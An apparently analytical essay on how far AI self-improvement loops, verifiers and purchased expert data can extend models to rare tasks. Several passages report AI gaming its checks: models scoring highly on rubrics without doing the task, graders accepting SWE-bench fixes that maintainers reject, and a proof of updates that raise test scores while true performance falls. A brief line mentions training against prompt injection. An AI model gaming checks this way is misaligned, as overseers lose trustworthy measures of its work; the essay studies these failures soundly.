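1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that eight attempts at a task include both successes and failures is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, 57% when it succeeds nine times out of ten, and 8% when it succeeds 99 times out of 100. The NorthCUA team therefore has the model attempt each task first and starts reinforcement learning on the tasks with mixed results. This keeps the early training useful, but someone or something still has to supply harder tasks later.

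A self-improving system can have plenty of problems at the right difficulty and still not practice the ones that matter. Schaul notes that such a system chooses the data it learns from, while the tasks people care about are usually hidden from it. He suggests giving it many narrow games, each with its own reliable score, because a single score for everything is much harder to design. A separate judge would then decide which games are worth playing. This division of work is promising for rare use cases, but someone still has to design a game for each rare skill or find a program that can.

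### Where researchers have built loops

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, gives rough evidence that verifiers matter. It sorts the papers by what each system improves and who validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal judges the changes and people audit the results. In the rest, either a person reviews every change or the loop runs with no human review. The survey also ranks the signals by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work, and finds that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated improvement. Papers in which a model corrects itself with no outside help have become rare.

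The survey covers a very young field. Three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the results. One person did all the classification and corrections.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, tried to measure the effect of checkability. They counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and gave each field a grade according to how a test of its practical work decides what is correct:

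1. A program test or an exact answer, as in software and olympiad mathematics.
2. A simulation, as in engineering design.
3. Reproducing a reported result, as in machine-learning research.
4. A physical procedure with an instrument, as in robotics and laboratory chemistry.
5. Experts' judgement, as in law and history.

Fifty-three of the 55 loops were in the first three grades. The other two were in robotics and law, and the legal one only sorted cases by criminal charge. Eight fields had no loops at all. Models score between 68% and 81% on exam-style questions in economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy, yet the legal loop was the only one in those five fields. Tan and colleagues conclude that checkability, more than the models' ability, determines where loops exist.

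The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a preprint in which the researchers promote their own self-improvement system, MetaRSI-v1. They included a system only if it reported a number on a named benchmark, which favours checkable fields. They also left out work they regarded as a training technique, and their list contains neither AlphaProof nor any of the practising robots described earlier. Good exam scores may also be poor evidence of practical ability, since in six fields where they could compare the two, scores on practical tests were 35 to 83 points lower than exam scores.

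The statistical evidence is also weak. Among the 17 fields with exam scores, the number of loops had a correlation of −0.67 with the checkability grade after allowing for ability, and 0.45 with ability after allowing for the grade. With so few fields, the difference in strength between these correlations could easily be due to chance. The count shows that researchers build loops where checking is easy, but not how many they tried elsewhere and abandoned, which would be better evidence of what makes a loop work.

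Tan and colleagues also claim that no loop creates capability and that every real gain comes from outside it. This seems to contradict Schaul, who thinks a closed system could go far beyond its initial knowledge. But they mostly disagree about where the system ends. Tan and colleagues count a verifier's output as outside information, whereas Schaul counts the verifier as part of the system.

### Checking whether a new version is better

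Besides a verifier that judges single attempts, a loop that runs unattended needs a gate, a program that decides whether to replace the current model with an updated one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

The proof treats each version as a computer program. A version counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current one outputs 0. A candidate can be written to run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this candidate, it has accepted one that is no better than the current version, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected an improvement, so no gate can be right about every candidate. A gate that makes random choices and errs up to a third of the time can't exist either,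 and neither can a search program that only has to find one improvement on a list whenever there is one.

This result is much narrower than it sounds, because it assumes that candidates can compute the gate's decision and run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version is close to a theorem from 1953. A gate can also be safe by being too strict, since one that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. Lean can still check finished proofs, because checking one is a finite task.

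If a developer limits both the length of each test and the number of candidates, the gate can test every candidate and the guarantees hold again, but only for the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls.

This drift is a more practical worry for the long tail than the self-referring candidate. Suppose people ask for 1,000 kinds of task equally often, and the gate tests ten of them. If an update raises performance by 10 points on each of those ten and lowers it by one point on each of the other 990, the test score rises by 10 points but average performance falls by about 0.9 points. The gate accepts the update, and may then accept similar ones. The proof shows that such a series can exist, but not how often real training produces one.

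### Transfer to tasks without a loop

Most rare tasks fail at least one of the four conditions. That would matter much less if practice on checkable tasks taught a model to handle unfamiliar ones. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver that can learn a new job within a single session. He considers it an open question whether the skills transfer that far.

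ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of this with recent scores. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September on a like-for-like basis, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its prompt. So a good part of a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks depends on the software around it.

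The rise shows that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays, which hardly any model could do six months earlier. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar work outside games. A game runs on a computer, responds to every move and can restart at any time, so developers can build thousands of similar games for models to practice on. The score doesn't show how much Astra practiced on such games. Each move in the test also gives the model immediate information about the rules, whereas a lawyer with an unusual filing may hear nothing for months.

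Gains outside games over roughly the same period were more modest. OpenAI says that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. OpenAI's November model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, by the company's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents were still well behind people on long tasks in a cross-platform test published the same month. Scores on these tests start from different levels, so the gains can't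 be compared directly with those on ARC-AGI-3. The tests also mostly cover familiar kinds of office and technical work, so they aren't clean tests of transfer.

Smaller models transfer poorly even between similar tests. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of desktop software than OSWorld. One model with 8 billion parameters had a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld but completed only 5.7% of the new tasks. Another fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. The new tasks may be harder, but GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of them. GPT-5.4 also learned to solve problems in the programming language Whitespace with an interpreter, while Kimi K2.5 mostly couldn't. Stronger models seem to transfer better, at least when they can test their ideas as they work.

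Transfer from a strong general model can only partly replace a bootstrapping loop. The model may start an unfamiliar task with enough skill to succeed sometimes, and may need fewer trials to improve, but it still needs feedback from the task to determine which of its guesses were right.

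## How much human data would still be needed

People usually provide the feedback when a model takes on an unfamiliar task, at least at first. AI developers pay specialists for this feedback on a large scale, and their spending gives some idea of how far bootstrapping has replaced human work.

### What developers buy

Developers mostly buy human data through firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts. Some experts demonstrate a task step by step. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, according to Forethought. Others grade a model's answers, or write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model can use to grade thousands of answers. Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna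 AI*.

Developers also buy practice environments, which combine a copy of some software with tasks and a way to grade the results. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell environments, and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

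Recordings of ordinary work are hard to use, though they seem like the cheapest option because people would be doing the work anyway. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that they are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

### Spending has kept rising

Synthetic data has spread without reducing what developers spend on people. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake, a rival, was approaching $1 billion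 a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

Some of this growth replaced business that Scale AI lost. Scale had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed most of the company. But Mercor and Handshake together now take in money at about twice that rate. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, double its value a year earlier.

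Nobody has published a reliable total for spending on human data. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI developers spent over $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. That looks high compared with the sellers' revenues. Mercor took in less than $614 million that year, and Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, the more established seller, takes in close to $1 billion a year. The $10 billion may include developers' in-house work, which isn't part of the sellers' revenues.

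Developers still spend much more on computing than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

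Rising spending on human data is compatible with successful bootstrapping. An expert writes a task once, and a model may then attempt it 64 times or more in training. At 64 attempts, a task that cost $200 to $2,000 works out at $3 to $31 per attempt, while an hour-long demonstration by an expert can easily cost $100. Developers have good reason to buy more hours of human work because practice lets a model get more training from each one.

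Some data sold as human-made may also be synthetic. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't using language models. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), though the salary figure presumably excludes contractors' pay.

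### The forecasts about public text

In the early 2020s, people worried about a different shortage, with several forecasts predicting that developers would soon use up the public supply of human-written text. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, thinks that limited high-quality web text did hold back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up for it. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from later training.

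Developers are therefore now short of tasks rather than text. Pretraining could draw on the whole web, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Another web's worth of text with the same mix of topics would have improved performance on rare use cases only slowly.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that developers lack the data for most kinds of work. Reed says the web contains plenty of writing about most tasks but few records of anyone doing them. Training a model on that writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

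Kourabi and Patel describe a project that shows how useful this exception can be. It started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and automatically filtered them down to 21,336 usable tasks (less than 5%), each with tests to check a solution. No experts had to write new tasks. There is no comparable archive of people negotiating a ceasefire or raising money for a company.

Reed's second argument is that even a model that learns very efficiently can't learn from data that doesn't exist yet. Customers reveal whether they like a product by buying it or leaving it on the shelf, and a simulator can't provide that information before they have had the choice.

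But a new employee also starts with no records of their own work and learns by doing it. Reed accepts this, and concludes that AI companies will have to deploy models throughout the economy for the models to get good at most things. So he disagrees with the optimists mainly about speed. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt at using it would fail. Such delays could add several years. That estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is believable because practice with a small fleet of robots sometimes made their performance worse.

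Reed also wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises broadly. September's ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken this point somewhat, though they cover only games.

McIntyre thinks the number of experts is a more immediate limit. His company builds environments to train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Making good tasks requires people skilled at such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply, according to Dagens PS. Foody and McIntyre both sell this work, so they have an interest in calling it scarce.

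One founder told Barber and Denain the opposite, that finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and checking their work is. Both views could be right, depending on the field. Lawyers are plentiful, but few people can test a rare kind of attack or repair a discontinued machine. Experts would then be scarcest in the rare use cases, which also have the fewest records.

### Buying skills one at a time

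In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says he thinks developers' spending on teaching models to use spreadsheets and web browsers reveals a weakness in the models. People don't practice every program they might ever use before starting work. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, Patel argues, developers are wasting money by teaching them these skills in advance. If they won't, systems that can do most human work are not close.

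Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist, who described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

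Patel agrees that a developer can teach a skill once and use it in millions of copies if the skill involves a common tool, such as a browser. But he says people underestimate how much of a job depends on one company or one situation.

For a rough estimate using the toy model from the start, suppose each kind of request needs 100 purpose-built tasks, again an arbitrary number. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for between 5,000 and 50,000 of the million kinds. If the developer started with the most common kinds, the purchases would cover 63% to 79% of use. Covering all million kinds would cost $20 billion to $200 billion, assuming someone could build and grade the tasks at all. So the purchases make commercial sense even if Patel is right about what they reveal, but they leave out most kinds of request.

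The sum does not account for transfer between tasks. AI laboratories are betting that RLVR will teach transferable skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem. As Patel describes the bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, inefficient training would not matter because the developer would pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

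The laboratories' remarks give this bet limited support. Reed reports that Patel repeatedly pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on whether reinforcement learning generalises, and that Amodei compared it to how pretraining generalised in the days of GPT-2. Reed finds the analogy weak. Amodei also told Patel that a model trained on short prompts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

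According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core business plan in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Even if Anthropic succeeds in automating AI research, it would still be unclear how the resulting systems would learn work in other fields.

### Learning from deployment

Patel expects the next big gains to come from what models learn while people use them. In his scenario for the end of 2027, an AI system works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains what the system learned that week into the shared model, perhaps by on-policy self-distillation. The next version can then try slightly less familiar work, and repeating the process extends the model further beyond the tasks it first trained on.

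Patel complains that developers waste this experience. He estimates that laboratories spend 30% to 50% of their computing on serving users, which teaches the model almost nothing. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's share was at most 27% in the first half of 2026, but even that share produces a lot of experience.

A simple version of this already exists in the programming tool Cursor, whose model suggests edits and keeps learning from which ones people accept, over more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns only one narrow skill from all those requests. Patel knows of no deployed model that learns different things for different users, because one user's sessions provide too little data for current training methods.

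Even with a better method, deployed AI systems would be slow to cover rare use cases. Patel expects diminishing returns, and asks whether the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. In the toy model, it often might. With a million kinds of request, the thousandth request has a 63% chance of being a kind that has never come up before, and the millionth still has a 15% chance. With a billion kinds, the millionth has a 44% chance, though each new kind would matter to very few people.

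Encountering a rare task once also doesn't mean a system has learned it. From a thumbs up at the end of a week, the system can tell very little about which of a thousand actions helped, and the user may have missed a mistake. Learning much from so little feedback would take far better sample efficiency than today's training methods have. Patel agrees, and in December 2025 he thought humanlike learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

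### A thousand people for four months

Davidson thinks AI research will solve the efficiency problem first. In his scenario, AI systems become good enough to automate AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and the systems find a way to learn roughly as efficiently as people do. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, and AI systems might reach it through better training, better use of the prompt, practice on synthetic data or some entirely new approach.

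After that, teaching the systems a job would not take long. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, Davidson says, four months would produce 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 × 4/12 is about 333 person-years, or 667,000 working hours. But what those hours are worth depends almost entirely on the learner:

| Sample efficiency compared with a person | Equivalent human experience |
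|---|---|
| The same | 333 years |
| 1/100 | 3.3 years |
| 1/1,000 | 4 months |
| 1/1,000,000 | 40 minutes |

Patel estimates that, during training, today's models learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans. The estimate is rough, and models learn much faster from their prompts, but it shows how much the plan depends on the new learner.

If someone builds that learner, the recordings would provide plenty of data for common jobs. An event that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times, more often than most people see it in a career. Recordings made in the same four months would still miss work done only at other times of year, and they would rarely show how a long project turned out. They also wouldn't always show why people did what they did.

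Today's market is small by comparison. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that covers about 3.7 million hours, enough for between five and six jobs on Davidson's plan. But people recording their normal work would presumably charge less, and Davidson's timetable assumes the whole world cooperates.

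The plan also assumes that 1,000 people do the job. If only 20 people still repair a certain kind of machine, four months of recording yields less than seven person-years of data, and reaching 333 would take almost 17 years. Davidson replies that for such roles the AI would shadow the person who does the work, like an apprentice. An AI that learns as efficiently as a person could learn the job this way, but one that needed ten times as much experience might not finish before the repairer retired.

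The harder question is whether AI research can produce this learner before data from the rest of the economy is available. Reed asks how automated researchers could tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how children learn.

Davidson answers that learning methods generalise well even though the networks they train generalise badly. The method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for sound and images. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering but also works for string theory. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then check it on a few real jobs.

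This is a good answer to Reed, but the examples support only part of it. The Transformer could learn in new fields, but it usually needed a great deal of data in each one. Only the human example shows an ability to learn in new fields from little data. Davidson also concedes that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved over time, and that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. His confidence is mostly about what happens after that automation.

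### Firms that keep their data

Much of the experience that AI systems would need belongs to companies, and many won't share it. A company's records may be its main advantage over its competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI system trained on those records. Davidson notes that AI sellers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson has two replies. An AI developer could pay the company more than it could ever earn by keeping the data to itself, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because the trained system would create value across the whole economy. Or the developer could train a separate system that only the company may use, preserving the company's advantage. Once one firm in a competitive industry had accepted such a deal, the others would find it hard to refuse. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive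 industries within a year of the rapid progress he expects.

He also says this could fail because owners may want to keep running their businesses or hold out for a higher price, employees may resist training their replacements, and firms may not trust the developer to keep its word. AI companies' behaviour suggests that trust will be a problem. According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories left Scale AI so that Meta couldn't find out which data they wanted most. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and had not resumed it by July.

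Companies can already buy exclusive training. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a growing number of companies want to own their AI systems, and offers to help them adapt open models with their own data. Foody is advertising a service, but the service is the kind of deal Davidson has in mind.

Exclusive deals divide up the data, which is a problem especially for rare work. If 50 firms each employ 20 people in a specialised job, their pooled recordings would provide Davidson's 333 person-years in four months, while each firm's own recordings would provide fewer than seven in that time. Davidson acknowledges that exclusive deals would slow learning. His argument from competition is also weaker for courts, public hospitals and other organisations that don't lose customers to faster rivals.

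Reed concludes from this that the owners of such data have more power than they realise and should use it. He thinks Europe in particular could benefit, since it has long experience in science and industry but little chance of building the leading models.

### Examples, problems, verification and access

People supply a self-improvement loop with examples of how to do a task, problems to practise on, checks on its attempts, and access to the world. Bootstrapping has affected these four inputs very differently.

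Bootstrapping has clearly reduced the need for human examples. AlphaProof learned from very few human proofs, and practice replaced most of the demonstrations for the block-pushing robots. Most bootstrapping systems still need a few examples to get started. Davidson points out that demonstrations stop being useful once a system is better than the best experts.

People need to write fewer problems where a program can generate them. Absolute Zero started from a single trivial example, and Kourabi and Patel describe a method that produces programming tasks by breaking working software and confirming that a test now fails. Elsewhere, their work has shifted from writing answers to building environments and thinking of hard tasks. That work goes out of date quickly. Barber and Denain report that developers may drop a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician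 who writes problems for Surge, told reporters that he writes questions he is sure no model will solve for two years, and then the latest ChatGPT answers one in half an hour.

Experts now mostly verify answers by writing a rubric or a test instead of marking each one. They then look for ways a model could get a high score without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this kind of cheating as a top concern, and one founder said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision. Reed cites a finding that even on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An expert still has to decide what counts as doing the task properly, though one decision may now cover thousands of attempts.

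Bootstrapping has done least to reduce the need for access to the real world, and practice can even increase that need. A robot needs real objects and someone to reset them, and a medical system needs confirmed diagnoses. An AI office worker needs permission to use a company's systems and a way to find out the results of its actions. The systems' owners can refuse access. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain.
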